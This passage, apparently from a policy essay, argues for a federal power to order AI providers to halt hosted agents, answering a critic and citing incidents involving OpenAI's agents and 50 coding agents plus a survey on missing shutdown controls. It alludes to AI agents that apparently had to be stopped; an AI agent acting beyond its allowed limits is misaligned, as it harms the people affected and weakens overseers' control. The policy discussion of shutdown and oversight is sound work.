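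Marlin also argues that the bill "controls providers, not crime", because criminals can run open or foreign copies that no US order can reach. This limits what a central power can do, but it isn't a reason to have no such power over the large hosted models. OpenAI's agents in July ran on a model that OpenAI controlled, so an order to the company could have reached them.

For the 50 coding agents, a federal order would be a poor substitute for the company's own controls, because it would go only to the model provider. But many companies may lack effective controls of their own. ITPro cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by Kiteworks, which sells data-security software. In that survey, 79 per cent had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time.
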